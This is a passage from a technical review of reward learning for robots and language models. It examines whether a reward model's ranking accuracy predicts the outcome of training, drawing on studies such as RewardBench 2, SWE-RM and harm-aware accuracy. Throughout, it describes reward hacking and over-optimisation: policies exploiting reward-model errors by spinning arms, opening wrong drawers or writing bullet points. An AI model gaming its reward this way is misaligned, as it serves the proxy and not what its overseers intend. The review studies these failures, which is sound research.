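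Planning with the true reward improved on the imitating policy in this task (a return of 1,090, against 898), so the search itself wasn't the problem. More labels fixed some cases. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search no longer lowered the return in the drawer task, but it still cut the return from 977 to 319 in a task where the robot slides a plate.

### Adding the trained policy's own runs

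Comparing the returns of a bad policy and a good one under the learned reward is a ranking test, and all three of Tien and colleagues' main rewards fail it. A designer without the true reward can run the same test by recording the trained policy, asking people to compare its runs with good ones, and checking whether the reward ranks them the same way. These pairs need a separate score because, as with the EARS evaluation set, a few bad runs would hardly change the overall score.

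This requires a full training run. Once the policy exists, anyone can see that the arm is spinning, but the labelled runs still help to distinguish a bad reward from bad training. They may not help with a later candidate reward, which could have a different loophole.

Finding a fault is also easier than fixing it. Tien and colleagues repeatedly added ten runs of the newest policy to the training data, labelled their pairs, and updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the policies were still poor.

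Other researchers have had more success. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that common methods of choosing which pairs to label often picked behaviour that the current policy no longer produced. Choosing pairs from the current policy's recent runs led to better policies for the same number of labels, and setting aside 20% or 50% of the labels for pairs from the whole history made the results worse. Bakshi and Bose likewise report that labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any other fix they tried.

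How the labels change the reward also matters. When a reward wrongly ranks a bad run above a good one, a learning algorithm can correct the ranking by raising the good run's score or lowering the bad one's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair method favours lowering the bad run's score, and it leaves the original reward unchanged where it already agrees with the labels. When they replaced this rule with the ordinary preference loss, the policies were worse and less stable.

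The repaired rewards usually still worked when used to train new policies. But in insulin dosing, training for longer than in the repair rounds eventually made the policy worse. A reward that passes a test on one policy's runs may still fail on the runs of a policy trained for longer.

### Looking for the fault before training

Running the initial policy takes much less compute than training a new one. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with Robometer, a reward model that scores videos of robots. The robot had to open the middle drawer of several. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of success raised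 the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6.

Most of the initial policy's failures achieved very little and scored low, which made the reward model look accurate. But opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, far above the 0.32 average for all runs, so training would tend to reinforce it. Luo and colleagues therefore propose labelling the initial policy's runs and checking whether any run with the wrong object scores above the average of the runs it could replace. This takes 120 to 512 runs, whereas training once takes 5,040. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

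It works only for faults that the initial policy already shows. Here, the robot opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time before any training. An untrained Reacher arm is unlikely to spin fast enough to reveal how the learned reward scores spinning. A designer would also have to know which kind of failure to label.

Another approach is to guess the misleading feature and build test pairs that separate it from the real one. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, made six small grid tasks for studying such features. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, calm water is a sign of success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

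Chen and colleagues' method chooses the most informative runs and has people place each one in a single ranked list. On a task with lava, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. The ordinary method's results varied widely across its five random seeds, mainly because the reward model learned the wrong goal in some of them. The evidence for an improvement is modest, and on one of the six tasks no method did well.

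Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models to prefer a robot that picks up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the training pairs. An ordinary reward model had an accuracy of 0.980 on new pairs of this kind, but 0.540 when the larger cube was blue. With camera images as inputs, accuracy fell from 0.833 to 0.167, so the model was mostly choosing by colour.

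The proposed solution is to collect a short reason with each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal representation, and training makes the preference depend on that direction and as little as possible on anything else. This raised accuracy with swapped colours from 0.540 to 0.820, or to 0.783 when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. The reasons were generated automatically and were always correct, but people's reasons may not be.

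In a separate set of robot tasks, Hwang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy on pairs unlike the training data and the success of the trained policies. That is far better than ordinary test accuracy did in Tien and colleagues' experiments, although the comparison covers only four ways of learning a reward. Such a test needs no policy training, but someone has to think of the right change to make. Swapping the colours was enough for the cubes, but a test for Feeding would have needed recordings of a spoon behind the person's head, made before any robot had tried to put one there.

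## Language models: how well reward model accuracy predicts the result of training

The robot studies in the last section each covered only a few tasks. Language models provide more evidence because developers routinely give their reward models a ranking test, and several groups have compared the test scores with the results of training.

### How accuracy became the standard measure

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples to get the initial policy. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, adjusts the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Most set-ups subtract a penalty from the reward model's score for KL divergence from the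 initial policy.

A trajectory here is a prompt with its response. The reward model scores only the finished response, so the return is a single number and doesn't grow just because a response is long. Both responses in a pair also start from the same prompt. These features remove several complications that arose with robots. To calculate ranking accuracy, developers only need to hold back some labelled pairs from training.

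Two projects can't compare their reward models' accuracies if each tests on its own held-out pairs, so researchers began to publish shared test sets. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the original RewardBench, from 2024, as the first such benchmark and the most widely used.

Early results suggested that accuracy could be misleading. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained some reward models on people's labels and others on a language model's labels, then had people judge the final policies. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the table shows how often the judges preferred the trained policy to the initial one. For harmless dialogue, it shows the share of responses they rated harmless.

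| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Trained policy, human labels | Trained policy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on every task, but their policies were no better on two tasks and worse on the third. The accuracy test somewhat favoured these reward models, because its labels came from the same source as their training labels. Two reward models per task are too few to show how strongly accuracy and policy quality are linked in general, but the study did have people judge the trained policies, which few later studies did.

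### Best-of-n selection

*Best-of-n* selection uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Researchers often test reward models this way instead of training a policy, because it takes less compute.

Best-of-n sampling tests a reward model much less severely than training does. The chance that best-of-n returns a particular response is at most n times the chance that the initial policy writes it in one attempt. The coverage factor in the earlier regret bound, taken relative to the initial policy's own responses, is therefore at most n. Training has no such limit, so it can make a response common that the initial policy would have written once in a billion attempts, and the reward model's training data may include nothing like it.

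### Why the winning score is too high

Even best-of-n exploits a reward model's mistakes. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error both have a standard deviation of one point. This reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If it picks the best of 16 responses, the winner's score will be about 2.5 points above average, but its true quality will be only 1.25 points above. The other half of its lead is error, because the response with the highest score is usually one that the reward model overrates.

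This is the *regressional Goodhart effect*. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out numerically how it depends on accuracy when quality and error both follow a normal distribution. There is also an exact formula:

share of the gain that is real = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

For best-of-16, with true quality still varying by one point, it gives these results.

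| Ranking accuracy | Gain in score | Gain in true quality | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.71 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 70% | 3.00 | 1.04 | 35% |
| 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 80% | 2.18 | 1.43 | 65% |
| 90% | 1.86 | 1.68 | 90% |

If errors behaved like this, accuracy would predict the outcome perfectly. More optimisation would keep raising true quality, though more slowly than the score.

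In practice, the true reward often falls as training continues. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern: optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's own score, while the true reward improves at first and then may decline. This decline, called *over-optimisation*, happens only when the reward model's errors get worse in the direction that training pushes the policy. In Reacher, for example, the faster the arm spun, the more the learned reward overrated it.

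Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a way to study this. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward and labels the pairs, smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the gold model then scores the trained policies. Larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect cases where the labels differ from what people want.

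### Ten reward models that took turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues used the same method to measure how well accuracy predicts results. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels each time. Each model then took a turn as the true reward with the other nine as candidates, which makes 90 combinations. The initial policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the starting point for all ten reward models. They optimised it against each reward model, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO, and calculated the share of the possible improvement that each candidate achieved:

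(true reward after optimising the candidate − true reward before) ÷ (true reward after optimising the true reward − true reward before)

Across the 90 combinations, the Spearman correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Candidates with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. In some combinations the true reward hardly fell as optimisation continued, but when a different model served as the true reward, that reward fell for nearly every candidate.

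A few unusual points are unlikely to explain these correlations, but the 90 combinations share ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 separate experiments would. The figures also aren't very stable. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 for what appears to be the same PPO setting as in the main experiment, and 0.67 with a moderate KL penalty.

The design also makes it fairly easy for accuracy to predict the results, because the reward models differed only in how many of their labels were wrong. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, the correlation for best-of-n was considerably lower than when they varied model size. They suggest this may be because the reward models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy.

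The choice of test pairs also made some difference. The most informative pairs for PPO had a very good response and a middling one, while those for best-of-n had a middling response and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so it matters more whether the reward model can rank very good responses. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

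### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that language models did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models. They trained three sizes of T5, a fairly small language model, to give long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained these reward models for different lengths of time, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the most accurate reward model did not produce the best policy.

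The problem is that the study evaluated the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies were about 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than that of the best reward model under study. Each of the three gets about 22% to 30% of pairs wrong, so it may score a policy higher because of its own errors.

Chance could also produce the paradox. If a study includes many moderately accurate reward models and only one that is the most accurate, one of the moderate ones will usually produce the best language model just through random variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues present their results as three-dimensional surfaces and report neither a correlation nor an estimate of how much repeated runs vary.

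They suspect that very accurate reward models cause overfitting. The result is possible, since reward models also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, such as how widely their scores vary. But this experiment is weak evidence that a designer should ever prefer the less accurate of two reward models.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built a harder benchmark and checked it against far more reward models. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including maths, safety and factuality. In five of them, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth domain has questions with several correct answers, such as "What is one colour of the rainbow?" A reward model scores well on these if it puts every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

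They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the initial policy. They scored the picks on seven standard tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual recall, most of which have checkable answers. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average test result was 0.87. With 113 reward models, a few points can't account for a correlation that high. But the models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get and less informative about the choice between two good models.

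The PPO experiments used 17 reward models to train policies and averaged the policies' results on nine tests. The initial policy averaged 54.1. The benchmark roughly identified poor reward models, but all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on it produced similarly good policies, which averaged about 60. A version of Tulu trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

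Part of this plateau may come from how Malik and colleagues chose the policies. For each reward model, they reported the best saved version of the policy across various training settings. This hides any later decline, so two reward models can look equally good even if one would have ruined the policy in a longer run. Reporting the best version is reasonable for developers who can test every saved version, but less so for those who have no trustworthy test.

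The plateau also applies only when the reward model and the policy match. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model from the policy, such as Llama Instruct, even if it was among the highest scorers on the benchmark. They dropped less when the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts came from different collections. A second setting of the KL penalty gave the same result, and other benchmarks didn't predict the drop either. Wen and colleagues couldn't have found the effect of a different starting model, because in their main experiment the policy and all ten reward models began as the same model.

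Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

How well accuracy predicts the result of training also depends on the test prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with improvement in training and was a much worse guide than accuracy on the training prompts. Wen and colleagues likewise found that the correlation for PPO weakened as they rewrote more of the test prompts. For a developer who has labels for the training prompts, accuracy on those prompts is probably a better guide than accuracy on a public benchmark.

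### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these that had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks, including 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3. They trained Qwen3-8B with each. The reward kept rising in both runs, but the policy improved only when Qwen3-14B was the reward model. With RRM-32B, its test results collapsed.

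The difference showed up in the reasons the models gave for their choices. In an example from the paper, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare the stated reasons with reference reasons, most of which Gemini had also written. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had bad reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

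They then defined a *fidelity score*, the share of pairs on which the reward model gets both the choice and the reasons right. They correlated it with the policies' average result on eight public benchmarks, some with checkable answers and others judged by a language model. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.95 for the fidelity score and 0.37 for ordinary accuracy.

This comparison appears to cover only seven reward models, including RRM-32B. Readers can recalculate the correlations without RRM-32B by using the published averages for the other six.

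| Test set | Accuracy, as reported | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, as reported | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

A single reward model thus accounts for most of accuracy's apparent failure to predict the result of training. Without that model, the fidelity score still predicts better than accuracy, but six points are too few to establish this reliably, and the gap on HelpSteer3 is small. Leaving out the best reward model as well lowers the HelpSteer3 correlations to 0.54 for accuracy and 0.67 for fidelity.

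That one failure still matters because a main purpose of a ranking test is to help avoid a collapse. Checking the reasons would have revealed the risk, which accuracy did not. But two of the seven reward models had been trained specifically to give reasons that match the references, so the fidelity score needs to be tested on reward models from other developers.

### Six reward models and personal taste

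In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, they had a language model write one response that met the user's stated needs and another that ignored them. People rated both kinds highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The best reward model chose the response that met the user's needs about 75% of the time.

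One paper claims that its benchmark predicts the results of best-of-16 sampling and PPO much better than other benchmarks do. It compared the benchmark only with two sets of personalised preferences, not with general tests such as RewardBench 2. The policy was a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger Qwen model judged its responses against each user's needs.

The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Both are higher than the correlations for the two alternatives, which were between 0.03 and 0.14, but they come from only six reward models. A random ordering of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four, and at least 0.26 about one time in three.

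These correlations also depend heavily on one reward model. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best results with both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 for best-of-n and 0.9 for PPO. There is no good reason to leave it out, but a correlation that rises from 0.37 to 0.9 when one model is removed is not a sound basis for choosing a benchmark.

Ma and colleagues give confidence intervals to show that the rankings are robust, but these cover only each reward model's accuracy on the benchmark, not chance variation in training, which may have been considerable. One policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on art and 0.02 on society. Two of the six policies ended up worse on average than the initial policy, and over-optimisation is a likely cause because PPO ran without a KL penalty.

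The judge agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were easy for a judge with access to the user's needs, because one response met those needs and the other was deliberately written not to. Agreement on such pairs is weak evidence of how well the judge scores the odd responses that an over-optimised policy may write.

### Whole runs by AI agents

A language model working as an agent may take dozens of steps, such as opening files, running commands and editing code, before it finishes a task. Several recent benchmarks test reward models on whole runs like these. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) compares pairs of runs with the same tools and user request, and finds that no reward model was best in every category. *CUARewardBench* (2025) contains successful and failed runs by seven agent models that operate a computer. To keep the difficulty moderate, it leaves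 out tasks on which no agent succeeded and tasks on which nearly all did.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) went on to train agents with their reward models. The agents fix bugs in real software, and a run succeeds if the repaired program passes its tests. Two early reward models performed about equally well in best-of-n selection, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the policy improved steadily with one, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

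Best-of-n depends only on which run scores highest, so Shum and colleagues looked for differences in the rest of the scores. They measured AUC, the chance that a random success scores above a random failure. CARD's ranking accuracy is the same measure, except that it only compares runs on the same task. The reward model that worked in training had an AUC 0.095 higher. It was also about three times better *calibrated*, so its scores were closer to the actual chance of success. With a badly calibrated reward model, runs that score 0.9 might succeed only 60% of the time.

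Both measures are sensible, but we can't tell from two reward models which measure matters, if either does, because any measure on which the models differ would seem to explain the collapse. Wen and colleagues found almost no correlation between calibration error and training results, 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. They measured calibration error differently, by checking whether the gap between two scores matched the chance of ranking the pair correctly, so the findings don't directly conflict.

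The experiments also clearly showed over-optimisation without any training of the policy. A reward model needs many examples to judge runs this long. Some reward models trained on fewer than about 5,000 runs did worse when they had more candidates to choose from, because each extra candidate was another chance for a failed run to get a mistakenly high score. Reward models trained on more than 20,000 runs generally kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

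The final version of SWE-RM raised one agent's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% by choosing among 32 runs. When Shum and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning, the trained agent's success rate was three percentage points higher than that of an agent trained only on software test results.

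## Why equal accuracy gives unequal results: the starting policy and the optimiser

The same reward model can improve one policy and badly damage another. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues at Princeton tested a reward model called InternLM2-1.8B-Reward that ranked 82.8% of their test pairs correctly. When they used it to train the language model OLMo-2-1B-SFT, it produced the largest improvement of 13 reward models. After they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it, a GPT judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's less than 1% of the time. The accuracy was 82.8% in both cases because calculating it doesn't involve the policy.

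An earlier paper by the same group, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that even an accurate reward model can make training very slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the initial policy usually writes.

### The gap between scores

Suppose a language model gives one of two responses to a prompt, the good one with probability p and the bad one with probability 1 − p. Its average reward is

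J = p × r(good) + (1 − p) × r(bad)

The network controls p through a number z, called a *logit*, where p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)). Training adjusts z in proportion to the gradient, which is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p) × [r(good) − r(bad)]

Scores of 1 and 0 give the same 100% ranking accuracy as scores of 0.51 and 0.50. But the difference between the scores is 1 in the first pair and 0.01 in the second, so the policy learns a hundred times more slowly with the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, raising p from 50% to 90% takes about 130 steps with the first pair and about 13,000 with the second.

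The factor p(1 − p) depends on the policy. It is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1%, so even widely spaced scores have little effect if the policy almost never writes the good response. The sparse reward for opening a drawer has the same problem, because an untrained arm gets a reward of zero every time.

For more than two responses, Razin and colleagues use the *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy writes to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to 1 ÷ ∛(reward variance), where the variance is measured under the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. This minimum applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, and learning can take longer. In the two-response example, the second pair of scores has 1/10,000 of the variance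 of the first, which raises the minimum time by a factor of 22 and the actual time by a factor of 100.

The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong is fast. The inaccurate model scores one excellent response far above all the others and ranks the others backwards. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but the policy quickly learns to give the excellent response if it already gives that response occasionally. A third theorem uses two reward models that each favour a different excellent response. Training is faster with the model whose favoured response the initial policy already writes.

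The last two theorems assume that the policy has a separate adjustable logit for each possible response, but in a real network a change that affects one response also affects others. All three theorems assume infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, while real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

Accuracy is still useful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, but Razin and colleagues note that accurate ones are usually harder to exploit. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters.

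### Pythia-2.8B and a perfectly accurate reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a fairly small language model, and used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs of responses that ArmoRM had labelled. The five differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, for which the initial policy had written the responses. For the other prompts, the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public data set. They made a sixth reward by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. The division doesn't change the order of the responses to any prompt, so the sixth reward is 100% accurate.

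They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained with RLOO, which compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. The ranks in the last column follow from the paper's rank correlations, which leave out ArmoRM itself.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Rank by early gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
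| 100% policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| ArmoRM, reduced on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | – |

On the common scale, each reward has a total variance of 1 over all prompts and responses, so ArmoRM's 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the variance in its scores is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and the policy can't learn from that because it doesn't choose its prompts.

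The perfectly accurate reward produced a smaller early gain than four reward models that ranked only 62% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. Even the unaltered ArmoRM was slower at first than some of the learned reward models. Accuracy helped more in longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell with the learned reward models.

Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the early gain, while accuracy had correlations of −0.28 on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. But these figures come from six rewards, one of them artificial. The other five have the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so they can't show which of the two matters. The artificial reward does separate them, but it is in effect ArmoRM switched off for half the prompts, and slow learning is what one would expect from that. (Razin and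 colleagues report similar trends with other proportions and other divisors.)

In four variations of the experiment, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was much weaker, between 0.26 and 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than variance alone in all five versions.

### Algorithms that rescale the scores

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix the example with 0.50 and 0.51 if every prompt had equally narrow scores. The common scale in the Pythia experiment already does this, but a common scale can't help when scores vary much more between prompts than within them.

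GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the scores for each prompt by the standard deviation of the sampled responses' scores. This would make 0.51 and 0.50 equivalent to 1 and 0 and remove the hundredfold difference in speed. Razin and colleagues' theorems don't cover this division. Their GRPO experiments compared only public reward models, not the reduced version of ArmoRM, so they don't show whether GRPO would train well with that version. Razin and colleagues warn that when the variance is low, noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and that multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise too. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards didn't change the trends.

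*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) similarly concludes that the division in GRPO helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. If the scores of 0.51 and 0.50 contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the worse response scores higher about 44% of the time. After the division, each of these mistakes has as much influence as a clear difference would. In the paper's experiment with a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, all else being equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

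*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division. It argues that the optimiser can safely take larger steps on prompts with low variance, and proves that GRPO converges faster than the same method without the division under certain conditions. This is compatible with the case against the division, because larger steps save time only if the small differences in score are mostly right.

### Changing the policy or the algorithm

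Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models to train several initial policies. The table shows the gain in true reward, again according to ArmoRM, for two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They fine-tuned the first on UltraFeedback, and the second is the developer's Instruct version.

| Reward model | Fine-tuned, RLOO | Fine-tuned, GRPO | Instruct, RLOO | Instruct, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
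| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.280 | 0.290 | 0.105 | 0.150 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.124 | 0.159 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.320 | 0.274 | 0.097 | 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.274 | 0.279 | 0.101 | 0.140 |

With RLOO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best choice for the fine-tuned policy and the worst for Instruct. With GRPO, it lost its lead on the fine-tuned policy, where the remaining differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

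High variance was not enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance on every policy, and its own score usually rose the most in training. But it was the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' responses, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong. Shang and colleagues sort individual errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

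| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| A response gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Harmless for a time |
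| A mediocre response that the policy often writes gets a low score | Can be helpful |

The fourth row is consistent with the Reacher experiments, in which a robot arm learned to spin at speeds that were absent from the recordings. The theorem behind the row covers a fixed length of training, and the starting probability it permits for the response shrinks exponentially as that length grows. A rare response with a very high score can therefore still become common if training runs long enough.

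The helpful error is the most surprising one. Shang and colleagues illustrate it with a small simulation of five possible responses. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. In one version, the policy starts by giving the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%. If the responses have nothing in common, each one's logit changes at the rate

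probability × (reward − average reward)

The average true reward at the start is 0. A candidate reward that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 has a starting average of −0.9. The initial rates of change are as follows.

| Response | Probability | Rate with the true reward | Rate with the mediocre response marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.050 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.400 | −0.050 |
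| Each bad one | 15% | −0.150 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's because the policy produces it more often. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the best response becomes less likely at first. Later, the policy changes slowly. If it gives the mediocre response 98% of the time and the best one 1%, the average reward is nearly 0.8, and the best response's logit rises at a rate of only about 0.002. If the reward function instead marks down the mediocre response, only the best response is above average, and the policy moves straight towards it.

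If we went by ranking accuracy, we would pick the true reward here, even though it is the slower one. It correctly ranks all seven pairs of responses that differ in true reward, while the candidate ranks four correctly and ties the other three, for an accuracy of 57%. We would make the same mistake if we picked the reward with the higher initial variance, which is 0.82 for the true reward and 0.19 for the candidate. The true reward's variance collapses only later, as the policy settles on the mediocre response.

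### How far the theorem reaches

The proof considers a single prompt and a policy whose logits are linear functions of its parameters. It also assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and responses that have nothing in common. The last assumption matters a lot because learning a mediocre response that resembles the best one can lead the policy to the best one. Shang and colleagues show that lowering the mediocre response's reward may be a mistake in that case. For example, holding a drawer's handle is a mediocre result but also a step towards opening the drawer.

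The guaranteed advantage is also modest at realistic probabilities. If p is the initial probability of the best response, the time with the true reward grows at least as fast as (1/p)^(14/13), while the time with the mediocre response marked down grows no faster than 1/p. When p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the ratio between these bounds grows by a factor of only 1.7, though the real gap may be larger.

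Removing the reward for mediocre responses helps only if training finds enough good ones. In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-1.7B had to write responses that began with a verb and in which each word started with the next letter of the alphabet. When meeting each constraint earned half a point, the model learned only the easier one. When only responses that met both constraints earned a reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

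### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turn the third row of their classification into a new measure. *Harm-aware accuracy* forgives a wrongly ranked pair if the rejected response scores below the policy's own average for that prompt, since training is then unlikely to make the rejected response more common:

harm-aware accuracy = (pairs where r(rejected) < max{r(preferred), r̄}) ÷ (all pairs)

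r̄ is the reward model's average score for the policy's responses to the prompt, estimated from ten samples. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one scores 0.4, and the policy's responses average 0.6. This pair is an error under ordinary accuracy because the rejected response outscores the preferred one, but it is correct under harm-aware accuracy because the rejected response scores below the policy's average. If the policy's average were 0.3, the pair would be an error under both measures.

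The measure can be too lenient. If the preferred response in this example was excellent, scoring it below average makes the policy worse by lowering the probability of that response.

To test the measure, they used RLOO to train four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each. ArmoRM again stood in for the true reward, to label the test pairs and score the trained policies. They report that harm-aware accuracy usually predicts the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy does, but its correlations stay below 0.4 and are sometimes negative. The published results for each reward model give these rank correlations.

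| Initial policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.4 | −0.1 | Just under 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The improvement comes from the two Llama models. For both, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also produced the largest gain, whereas choosing by ordinary accuracy would have given up 26% of the possible gain on the larger model and 18% on the smaller. On OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have given up 22%, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures rank the reward models identically. This base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions, so its average score is probably too low for harm-aware accuracy to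 exclude many errors.

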